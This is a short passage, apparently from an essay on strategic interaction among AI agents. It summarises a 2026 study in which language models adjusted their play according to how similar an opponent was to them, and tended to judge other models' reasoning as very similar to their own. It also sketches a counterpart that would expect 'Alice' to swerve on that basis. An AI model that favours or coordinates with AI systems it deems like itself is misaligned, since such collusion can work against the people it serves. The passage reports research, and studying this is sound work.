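*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports experiments with even less information, in which language models learned only how similar their opponent was to them. Some models responded to this consistently across games, but the models differed greatly from one another. When models had to judge similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they systematically concluded that it was very similar to their own. A counterpart with this tendency might read Alice's policy, judge it similar to its own, and expect her to swerve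 because it would.
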